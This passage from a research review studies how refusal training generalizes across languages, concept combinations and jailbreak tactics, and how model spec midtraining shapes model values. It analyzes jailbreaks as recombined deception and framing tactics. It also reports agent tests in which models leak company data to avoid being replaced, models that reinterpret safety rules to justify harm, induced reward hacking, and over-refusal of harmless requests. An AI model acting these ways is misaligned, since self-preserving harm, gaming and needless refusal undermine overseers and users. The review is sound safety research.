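The attempted fix adds a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The classifier strengthens the direction linked to refusal when it classifies a request as harmful and weakens that direction otherwise. Its threshold is set using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. Across the three models and six rarest languages, the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 34 percentage points to 54.5. Without the target-language examples, the method made Llama worse. In Qwen, about two thirds of the remaining failures were harmful requests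 that the classifier correctly flagged but the model still did not refuse.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines where a model's representations of English and several Indian languages converge. A probe could identify a request's language almost perfectly in the first layers and near the end of the network, but only 40% of the time in the middle, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. In the middle layers, the directions that distinguish harm in English and in the Indian languages were closely aligned (0.90, where 1 means identical), though the English signal was at least 1.5 times as strong as any other. The change in activations that accompanied refusal came later and was nearly unrelated to the harm direction. Such a model could detect harm in every language and still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

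Two studies show limits to this explanation. Ifebi and colleagues found that harm was easy to detect from the activations in most of their 18 languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu the signal faded almost to chance in the later layers. Oppong and colleagues worked with native speakers on requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction reappeared when they recalculated it in each language. Less than 10% reappeared in every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where 27% did.

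A small shared component could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, so a low percentage does not contradict Aziz and colleagues. But several values were negative, including those for Amharic in Llama and Swahili in Mistral. A negative value means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, which conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' findings for Amharic in Llama. The two groups used different requests and calculated the reference direction from different languages, and either difference could explain the conflict. Oppong and colleagues only measured activations, so their results do not show how changing the direction would affect refusals.

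### A grammatical rule learned in another language

The models in all these studies had already been trained on text in many languages, in proportions unknown outside the companies that built them. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, so they could choose which language contained the evidence for a rule. They call this a cross-lingual poverty-of-the-stimulus setting.

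The rule was hierarchical verb agreement, in which "The key to the cabinets" takes "is", not "are". Simple sentences such as "The dogs play" also fit the linear rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun.

Each model first learned from 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian or Japanese. In one condition, half of the text consisted of sentences with a noun between subject and verb and at least one embedded clause, which support the hierarchical rule. In the other, the researchers removed all sentences with either feature. Every model then learned from 50 million tokens of English that also lacked such sentences. In this second stage, the researchers froze the main body of the network, so only its representations of individual tokens could change.

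The test used pairs of English sentences, as POSH-BENCH does, so guessing scores 50%.

| First language | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain | Gain with no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | +5.45 | +0.79 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | +1.68 | +0.77 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | +1.04 | +0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | +0.53 | −0.26 |

The English row is the baseline because its evidence was in the same language as the test. German evidence was about 30% as effective. The gains from Russian and Japanese were too small to distinguish from zero. Japanese verbs do not change with the number of the subject, so Japanese text could only have taught the model about nested structure in general.

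The last column comes from an experiment on vocabulary overlap, meaning the tokens that occur in both languages' texts. A model identifies each token by a number, and the researchers gave every shared token a new number in the second stage so that the model could not connect it with anything learned in the first. In the English row, the second language was therefore English with the same grammar and words but new token numbers. Almost all of the gain still disappeared, and the researchers could not distinguish the remainder from zero in any language.

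Keeping just 1,000 shared tokens restored the gain, to 5.76 points for English and 2.69 for German. Because frequent tokens make up much of any text, these 1,000 accounted for 60% of the English text when English was also the first language, and about half of it when the first language was German. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore understate the overlap when they call it a minimal bridge between the languages.

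The models were small and learned poorly, getting nearly 40% of the pairs wrong even with direct evidence in English. On a second test, with 130 naturally occurring pairs, the gain from English evidence was larger, at 8.53 points, but German evidence appeared to lower the score by 2.54 points. Only the English result was statistically reliable. Yamaguchi and colleagues make no claim about how children learn, and they warn that the results may not apply to ordinary multilingual training, in which the whole network keeps changing.

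### What has to be shared

The new symbols in the coded English are like "jump" in SCAN. The network had already learned how subjects and verbs behave, but it could not apply that knowledge to the new symbols because of how it represented them. In both the grammar and the refusal studies, a model seems to apply a rule to new surface forms when it represents them like the forms it learned the rule from. Pretraining can create this similarity, so the refusal examples don't always have to. English refusals then extend to French because the model represents a harmful request similarly in both languages. They extend poorly to Bashkir because pretraining included too little Bashkir for the model to represent the request as it does in English.

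Large models probably don't connect languages through shared words. Directions from Thai and Chinese worked in English, despite the different scripts. Refusal was very poor in Bashkir and Tajik, even though they share the Cyrillic alphabet with Russian and Belarusian. The small models may have depended on shared tokens because each was trained on only two languages, one after the other, with most of the network frozen during training on the second. A model trained on dozens of languages together, including translations and pages that mix languages, has other ways to learn that two words mean the same thing.

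The evidence that pretraining makes the difference is also indirect. Languages with more pretraining text tend to have more instruction and safety data, and developers test them more often. Krasnodębska and colleagues controlled the refusal examples but not the models' pretraining data. To separate the causes, someone would have to pretrain several models with different amounts of, say, Tajik, train them all on the same English refusals, and compare how they respond to harmful requests in Tajik.

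A shared representation also does not guarantee a refusal, as Qwen's remaining failures show. A developer who finds a gap in refusals in some language therefore needs to know whether the model detects the harm. If it does, a few dozen examples in that language may be enough to recalibrate its refusals; otherwise, the model probably needs to learn more of the language first.

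## Refusal of new combinations of tactics and concepts

A request can differ from the refused requests in a model's training in tense, sentence pattern or language, or in several ways at once. For example, someone could ask in French for a story about how people used to steal cookies from the jar. Requests can also combine subjects, and two harmless subjects can be harmful together. Refusal therefore has to extend to new combinations of familiar parts, the same kind of generalization that the SCAN and COGS benchmarks test with commands and sentences.

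### Abstaining from rivers

If a model refuses something its latest training did not cover, earlier safety training may be the reason. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless subjects such as rivers. Their benchmark, SELECT, takes 394 concepts from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. "Rivers" sits below "water bodies" and above "the Nile", so the graph determines which questions the model should refuse. A model made to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but it should answer questions about oceans or water bodies in general.

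The researchers call the share of questions about narrower concepts that a model refuses its generalization. Specificity is the share of questions about broader and neighboring concepts that it answers. They compared five techniques:

- a short prompt that tells the model to abstain from the concept;
- a longer prompt that adds six worked examples and asks the model to reason first;
- activation steering, which checks the model's activations for the concept and, if it is there, pushes them along a refusal direction;
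- supervised fine-tuning on 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary answers;
- the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

The table gives averages, in percent, for the four open models on which they tried every technique.

| Technique | Single concepts: generalization | Single concepts: specificity | Combinations: generalization | Combinations: specificity |
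|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 54.1 | 79.3 | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Prompt with examples | 71.9 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 54.0 |
| Activation steering | 60.7 | 86.4 | 72.8 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 69.2 | 90.4 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 46.1 | 85.1 | 60.3 | 68.7 |

Fine-tuning generalized best, but half of the refusals in its training data were about narrower concepts, which gave the model direct evidence, absent from the short prompt, that the rule covered them. Under prompting and steering, Llama 3.1's refusal rate was 20 to 60 percentage points lower for concepts five levels below the target than for concepts one level below it.

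Gaps in the models' knowledge explain only part of this. When the researchers asked the models whether one concept was a kind of the other, the models were wrong in about 35% of the cases where abstention had failed to generalize. In most of the rest, the model could apparently classify the concept correctly, for example by identifying the Nile as a river, but still answered instead of abstaining.

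SELECT includes 156 combinations, such as "dumping plastics in rivers". Each combination was itself the target, so SELECT tests whether a model can learn a rule that applies only when both parts are present, not whether a model that refuses two things separately will also refuse them together. The models tended to learn broader rules. Compared with single concepts, specificity fell by 13 to 23 points for every technique, while generalization rose.

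When each technique's two scores are added together, fine-tuning (138) and steering (137) are the best techniques for combinations, and every technique scores 2 to 11 points lower on combinations than on single concepts. Vasisht and colleagues instead judge each technique by the gap between its two scores, which makes fine-tuning the best for single concepts and the worst for combinations. The gap measures only balance, so a model that refused half of all questions at random would have no gap. The sum is more informative because random refusal always gives 100.

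Some requests are harmful only because of how their parts combine. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, give the example of a question about a photograph of food. Asking how to serve the dish is harmful only if the food is spoiled, while asking for a description is harmless either way. They found that all five public benchmarks they checked had a shortcut that let a classifier predict the labels from the images alone.

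Their own test pairs both safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe and requests to act, so only one case in each group of four is harmful. A classifier given only the photograph cannot tell a request to describe the food from a request to serve it, and one given only the request cannot tell fresh food from spoiled, so neither can pick out the harmful case more than half the time. Probes on two models' activations picked it out 96% and 93% of the time, so the activations contained the necessary information. A test of refusal needs the same design, because if every question about dumping in the test is also about rivers, a model can pass by refusing all questions about dumping.

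### A dictionary of tactics

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer out of a safety-trained model. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested. But they are getting harder to find. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold.

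If each new jailbreak were a new invention, developers could only respond after the fact. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, propose that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of old tactics. They used language models to extract tactics from 32 papers published over two years and to describe each one in words. The tactics are, broadly, forms of deception, framing and disguised wording. The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* puts the number of extracted tactics at 16,901, which the researchers compressed into a dictionary of about 397 primitives. (The page calls this a compression of about 35 times, but the two numbers give 43. The lower figure would fit if only about 13,900 of the tactics went into building the dictionary.)

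The compression relies on sparse reconstruction. Write each tactic as a list of numbers $x$, and each primitive as a list $d_j$ of the same length. The aim is to approximate the tactic as a weighted sum,

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

in which most of the weights $z_j$ are zero. A standard way to do this is to choose the weights that minimize

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

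The first term is the error. The second penalizes the use of primitives, so a primitive gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the dictionary has three primitives:

- $A = (2, 1, 0, 0)$
- $B = (0, 0, 1, 0)$
- $C = (1, 0, 1, 0)$

Suppose a new tactic is $(6, 3, 5, 1)$. The sum $3A + 5B$ gives $(6, 3, 5, 0)$, which misses only the final 1. The squares of the tactic's numbers add up to 71, and the error accounts for 1 of that, so two primitives explain about 99% of the tactic, which makes it a recombination. Another tactic, $(0, 0, 5, 12)$, is mostly new. Its best approximation is $5B$, which explains 25 out of 169, or 15%, and no other weights do better because every primitive has a zero in the last place.

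Sparsity matters because a large enough set of primitives can reproduce almost anything. With all three primitives and negative weights, the dictionary above can match any list that ends in zero, so a perfect match would not be evidence of recombination.

To test the hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before August 15, 2024 and used it to reconstruct tactics from later attacks. Each reconstruction used about five to seven primitives on average. Their score for how well the dictionary explained unseen tactics rose as they built it from more of the earlier attacks, then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. They interpret the leveling off as a sign that new attacks introduce fewer and fewer new elements.

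### Millions of combinations

Even if attackers never invented another primitive, they would have plenty of combinations to choose from. Rounding the dictionary up to 400 primitives, the number of pairs is

$$\binom{400}{2} = \frac{400 \times 399}{2} = 79{,}800,$$

and the number of triples is

$$\binom{400}{3} = \frac{400 \times 399 \times 398}{6} = 10{,}586{,}800.$$

There are about 83 billion sets of five tactics, and an attacker can apply any of them to any harmful request. The practical question is whether training on a sample of these combinations teaches a model to refuse harmful requests that use the others.

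In one case it would do so completely. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two tactics that leave the harm in a request unchanged, and suppose the model's rule $h$ ignores each of them whatever request it is applied to. Then

$$h(g_2 \cdot g_1 \cdot x) = h(g_1 \cdot x) = h(x),$$

and the same steps work for any number of tactics. A model that had learned 400 separate lessons would handle all 83 billion sets of five. The first step, though, requires the model to ignore $g_2$ in a request that already contains $g_1$. Training on one tactic at a time only shows that it should ignore $g_2$ in plain requests. A rule that refuses plain requests and requests with one tactic, but answers those with two, fits the same examples.

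Software testers face similar numbers of combinations and measure what share of them a set of tests covers. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a data set. A training example that uses six tactics contains 15 pairs and 20 triples, so covering all 79,800 pairs would take at least 5,320 examples. If each example used six tactics picked at random, 16,000 examples would cover about 95% of the pairs but only about 3% of the triples.

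A developer can therefore feasibly cover all the pairs, but covering the triples takes more than half a million examples, even if they are arranged perfectly. Testers usually stop at small combinations because they assume that interactions among only a few factors cause most failures, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. This assumption is empirical, and an attacker who learns that a developer has covered all the pairs has a reason to try triples.

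As with SCAN, coverage also depends on how the model represents the parts. *RACC* (2026) takes a step toward measuring such coverage for safety tests by counting the safety concepts, and combinations of them, that a set of prompts activates inside the model.

### Training on combinations

In the closest harmless parallel, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), models had to write a short paragraph on a given topic that displayed several language skills at once, such as metaphor or a particular kind of reasoning. The experiment divided 101 skills into two groups by category. Fine-tuning included combinations of skills from the first group only, while skills in the second group appeared one at a time, much as "jump" does in SCAN. The table shows how often LLaMA-2 13B wrote a fully successful paragraph combining skills from the second group.

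| Fine-tuning texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Practice with single skills made the model much better at each skill but barely helped it combine three or more. Practice with combinations did help, including with skills it had never seen combined. So the model learned something about combining in general. It did not learn a rule that works at any depth, since success fell to 9% at four skills and 2% at five. (Mistral 7B benefited more from single skills, so how much a model needs combinations depends on the model.)

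In experiments on reasoning, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also found that models could recombine parts only after training on examples that combined them. For one type of part, shallow combinations helped more than deep ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) is more encouraging. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, a small model produced solutions with a pattern that the researchers had removed from training.

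Adding more examples of the same combinations seems to help much less than adding new combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that even with four times as much training data, image classifiers' accuracy dropped by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations, whereas training on more varied combinations improved generalization. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for image generators.

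Dabas and colleagues applied this idea to refusal with adversarial skill compositional training (ASCoT), which rewrites harmful requests using varied combinations of primitives and trains a model on the results instead of on separate examples of known attacks. They report that it made two open models substantially more resistant to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation. A wider range of primitives helped in a way that more data alone did not, and deeper combinations helped against more complicated attacks. One of the trained models resisted most families of attack better than o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI.

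Like the past-tense repair, this kind of training could teach a model to refuse too much, in this case any request that uses the tactics. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model only on adversarial prompts lowered attack success on one test from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. But the model then refused 74–84% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, up from 20–22%, and at least 32% of plainly harmless requests, up from 4.5%.

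Dabas and colleagues report that ASCoT kept over-refusal low, at rates similar to those of the commercial reasoning models they tested. Low over-refusal on harmless requests that use the same tactics, such as a French story about how people used to bake cookies, would show that the models learned to judge the request separately from the tactics. If over-refusal is low only on ordinary harmless requests, the models may have learned to treat the tactics themselves as a warning sign.

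### Whether new attacks are really recombinations

ASCoT's success is weaker support for the recombination hypothesis than it seems. Zhao and colleagues' model improved even on skills it had never practiced in combination, and a safety-trained model might likewise get better at resisting tactics missing from the dictionary. The varied training would then work whether or not attackers recombine old tactics. A developer could test which explanation is right by removing 50 of the primitives, training on combinations of the rest, and testing on attacks that depend on the missing 50. If the model resisted those attacks, the dictionary would be useful as a source of variety, and its completeness would matter less.

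The reconstruction results also need a baseline for comparison. There are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, so a method that searches them will often find a set that looks like a good explanation. Broad primitives make this easier, since some form of "misleading framing" fits most attempts to mislead a model. Language models also wrote the descriptions, and they may describe an unfamiliar tactic in familiar terms, which would hide the novelty the test is meant to detect.

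Sparse autoencoders, which apply a similar method to a network's activations, show that this is a real danger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. On real activations, an autoencoder whose features were kept close to their random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic interpretability scores for autoencoder features can be surprisingly similar whether the underlying network is trained or has random weights.

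The two papers show that the dictionary of tactics needs to be compared with a control dictionary of the same size, built from something unrelated such as advertising techniques. Researchers could use the control to reconstruct the later tactics. If it did nearly as well, the hypothesis would lose most of the support it gets from reconstruction. Neither paper studied jailbreaks, so they do not show that the dictionary of tactics is wrong.

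Another limit is that the attacks in papers probably resemble each other more than attacks in general do, because researchers often build on published tactics. The papers end in November 2024, so the "unseen" attacks came from only about three months after the cutoff. If the score levels off over such a short period, attackers may have run out of ideas, the researchers publishing then may all have been working on similar ones, or the score may have reached the highest level that the scoring method tends to award.

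A dictionary could also miss new ways of delivering a request. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) found that safety results changed when they spread a request over several turns or images, or translated it, without changing its meaning. ASCoT's results on multi-turn attacks suggest that training on text tactics can help with some of these changes, but a dictionary extracted from prompts in one format provides little information about a format that does not exist yet.

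The most direct test would be to freeze the 2024 dictionary and apply it to attacks from 2025 and 2026. If the hypothesis is right, the dictionary will still explain them with a few primitives, and clearly better than the control dictionary does. A model trained on combinations of its primitives will also resist the well-explained attacks better than the poorly explained ones. The hypothesis would lose support if the score fell steadily, or if there were a run of successful attacks like the invented tactic $(0, 0, 5, 12)$, where most of what makes the attack work lies outside the dictionary's primitives.

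## The same examples, two generalizations: model spec midtraining

Most of the remedies so far add training examples, such as past-tense refusals, matched harmless requests or new combinations of tactics. A developer can also keep the same examples and change the training that comes before them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by teaching models the reasons behind the examples.

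Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In model spec midtraining, a language model writes a large, varied set of documents about a model spec, and the model in training learns to predict their text, as it would in pretraining. The documents include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The model then goes through ordinary fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate the behavior in the spec. Li and colleagues suspected that training on such conversations often fails to generalize because the conversations underdetermine the intended rule.

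### The cheese experiment

Suppose a developer wants a model to value things that are affordable and accessible, but has only conversations in which an assistant expresses opinions about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. A model could learn at least three things from them:

- to prefer affordable things;
- to prefer things associated with American culture;
- to prefer certain cheeses, and nothing more.

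Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of the base Llama 3.1 8B model on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

The test questions had nothing to do with cheese. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred the more affordable options in subjects such as art, transportation and fashion. The model trained on the other documents gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic and cultural policy. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random seeds.

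The documents had to give the value as the reason for the preference. According to The Decoder, it was not enough for the value and the behavior to appear together in the training data.

### A prior that the experimenter sets

Linguists use the same design to study people. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* describes experiments that teach people a miniature language that fits several rules, then test them on forms they have never met. In one, people learned phrases like "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but never heard two modifiers together. When they had to combine modifiers, they reliably preferred orders like "two fluffy dogs", with the adjective next to the noun. This shows that people have a bias but not where it came from, whereas the researchers in the cheese experiment know the source of the difference because they created it. If the affordability rule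 and the pro-American rule predict the cheese conversations equally well, the choice between them depends only on the prior, as it did under weak sampling.

Li and colleagues also tested whether documents full of pro-American values could make a model pro-American by themselves. They trained models on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

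Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made the check stricter when they approximately repeated the experiment on six models. Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows the value in question. They calculated

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{documents only}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

which is zero if the documents and the cheese simply add their separate effects. For example, suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither, 50% with the documents and 45% with the cheese. Separate effects would add up to 55%, so only a score above that shows that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese.

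Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for pro-American values and none for affordability. OLMo's positive result for pro-American values could mislead, because the model was more pro-American with the documents alone than with the documents and the cheese data together. The documents only softened a decline that the cheese data caused.

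Baines and colleagues trained each model once and did not have all the original data or scoring code, so their results don't overturn the original finding. They do suggest that the effect is small and unreliable in models of this size. Repeating the experiment also wouldn't establish which generalization a model has adopted, because other rules may give the same answers on the test. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, a 2020 paper on grammar, points out this limit of the design. A model that favors American policies, for example, might have learned a broader political outlook.

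### From cheese to company email

The main safety experiment used agents, models that carry out tasks with tools instead of just replying. The model runs a company's email, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. The researchers call such actions misaligned. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations without tools, so the experiment involves a large distribution shift from training.

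The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why "the ends justify the means" is poor reasoning for a model with limited knowledge. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The baseline model was fine-tuned on conversations that include written reasoning about the spec, but not on the documents. Baines and colleagues later re-measured the released models. The table gives the share of test runs with a misaligned action.

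| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The result for Qwen2.5 is strong and holds up. On Qwen3, the re-measured advantage over the baseline is only about three percentage points, and most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Training on documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning still beat the baseline on both models.

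Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. On Qwen2.5, models first trained on the documents needed about 40 times fewer examples to match fine-tuning alone. On Qwen3, they needed 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These savings don't count the documents, which a developer also has to generate and train on. With enough examples, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up on Qwen3, and both methods approached zero. Because both scored so low, the test can't show whether one method would still be better in harder situations.

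The agent tests also used a different training order from the cheese experiment. They started with models that had already been trained as assistants because the team wanted to know whether the method helps with production models, as one of the researchers explained in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also started from such a model when it adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash, and found that midtraining could remove the model's ability to call tools. Without tools, a model can't send a harmful email, so low misalignment in an agent test means little until someone has checked that the agent still works.

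### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Some developers think a spec should explain its rules, because a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule does not mention. Others think values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, so a spec needs more detailed rules. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, one added the values and motives behind each rule, and one divided each rule into many subrules. The two expanded specs were the same length, and every model trained on the same amount of text.

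Both additions reduced misaligned actions compared with rules alone. The researchers also counted how often a model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify doing harm, which they call policy misuse.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

In an example from The Decoder, a model treats its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule is meant to prevent, and concludes that the rule permits harm to stop it. The words "avoid irreversible actions" could mean that the model should not take such actions, or that it should make sure nobody does. People in the experiments by Nichols and colleagues usually chose the narrow reading of a prohibition after seeing a few violations, but a model may not. An explanation can rule out the broader reading if it makes clear that the rule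 exists to limit what the model does on its own authority. A subrule can do the same, but only if its writer thought of this misreading.

The comparison covers five rules, two related models and one kind of misbehavior. The difference on Qwen3 is 2% versus zero, so most of the evidence for explanations over subrules comes from Qwen2.5. Explanations also have to be specific, since the same study found that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as telling a model to behave like an ethical human.

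### When a few examples contradict the documents

The cheese conversations were perfectly ambiguous, but real training data contains mistakes. To study the effect of a few contrary examples, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and others read about clerks who maximize profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments for which both rules pick the same crew. On test voyages where the rules pick different crews, a 110-billion-parameter model that had read the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and a copy that had read the profit documents maximized profit 92% of the time.

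The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the assignments with ones that favored the opposite rule. The charter model, which had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents, now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model maximized profit 46% of the time.

This is roughly what a good learner should do, though Baines and colleagues describe it as brittleness. The other 98% of the assignments fit both rules equally well, so the 164 are the only evidence about which is right, and they all favor the profit rule. To allow for some errors in the data, suppose each is only ten times as probable under the profit rule as under the charter. Ten of them would still outweigh a prior of a billion to one in favor of the charter. Without the 164, both rules would fit equally well, and a prior could decide between them. Language researchers deliberately vary the amount of such evidence.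 In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023), they trained models on sentences that fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule, and controlled how many disambiguating sentences to mix in.

The agent results are more worrying. Baines and colleagues took Li and colleagues' fine-tuning conversations for Qwen2.5 and reversed the assistant's behavior in 2% of them. The other 98% demonstrated the spec rather than being neutral, but misaligned actions still rose from 6% to 31% with the documents. Without the documents, they rose from 44% to 65%, so the documents kept the rate much lower but did not make the model less sensitive to bad examples. With 20% reversed, the model with the documents was back at the starting model's 67%. Qwen3 was more robust and did not return to its starting level until 80% were reversed.

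Asking a model about its values would not reveal such a change. The charter model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often after the 164 contrary examples as before. Google DeepMind likewise found that its early midtrained models could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

### Rules that appear only in the documents

In this experiment, describing a rule in documents only partly made up for leaving it out of the fine-tuning examples. The charter had seven clauses that could decide an assignment, and Baines and colleagues left two of them out of the examples. Models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without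 applying them to any cases.

Fine-tuning can also weaken rules that its examples leave out. In a second experiment, models read about an invented version of Python with eight unusual rules. Before fine-tuning, the largest model used four of these rules 75% of the time when a problem called for them. After 1,024 training examples that mostly demonstrated the other four, that rate fell to 50%. Something similar happened on SCAN, where fine-tuning on the original commands stopped a transformer from applying what it had learned about verbs to "jump". If refusal training works the same way, a model that has learned a spec covering twenty kinds of harm could become worse at refusing ten of them after fine-tuning on refusals for the other ten.

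### Model size and reinforcement learning

Larger models don't consistently benefit more. Baines and colleagues found no effect on behavior in a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount of midtraining they tried, but clear effects in larger models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method that teaches a model to associate bad behavior with a special marker. The method worked at 120 billion parameters but did not work robustly at 30 billion or 550 billion. They attribute this to sensitivity to the training settings. Google DeepMind's team spent many weeks without a positive result before midtraining improved results on most of its safety tests.

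Current models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning, which the original study did not test. In the trading world, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew.

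OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes midtraining a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs behaving well or badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two kinds of stories still led to different answers on multiple-choice questions that resembled them, but average scores in agent tests were indistinguishable. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. The conflict could be due to the different documents or to the later training, which rewarded harmless behavior at Anthropic but included no safety training at OpenAI.

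### Setting the prior badly

The method can instill bad values as well as good ones. The cheese experiment gave one model political opinions as readily as it gave another a preference for affordable things. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the method with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by violating the intent of a request. Documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking raised its frequency from 4.7% to 9.1% in their most capable model, and documents describing the opposite lowered it to 3.5%. None of the documents contained demonstrations. Realistic later training removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviors, such as deception, but some milder effects remained.

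Documents about well-behaved AIs may influence a model more than documents about misaligned ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave them questions with one acceptable and one misaligned option. Adding stories and articles about misaligned AIs to the training data raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, while adding ones about well-behaved AIs lowered them to 9%. On questions about situations that the added documents did not cover, those about well-behaved AIs still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about misaligned AIs had no effect.

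Training on a well-meant spec can also make a model overgeneralize. Google DeepMind warns that a model trained on too much data of the form "if X, then do Y" may learn to do Y whether or not X holds. When its team fine-tuned a model to ask for clarification of unclear requests, the model began to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" Similarly, if every document shows an AI declining a harmful request, the documents fit the rule "decline all requests" as well as they fit "decline harmful requests", and a model that learned the first rule would over-refuse.

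### A cheese experiment for refusal

Li and colleagues' agent tests measured harmful actions that a model chose for itself, so they do not show whether midtraining would help a model refuse a reworded request. Their design would suit that question, because refusals of present-tense requests, like the cheese conversations, fit more than one generalization.

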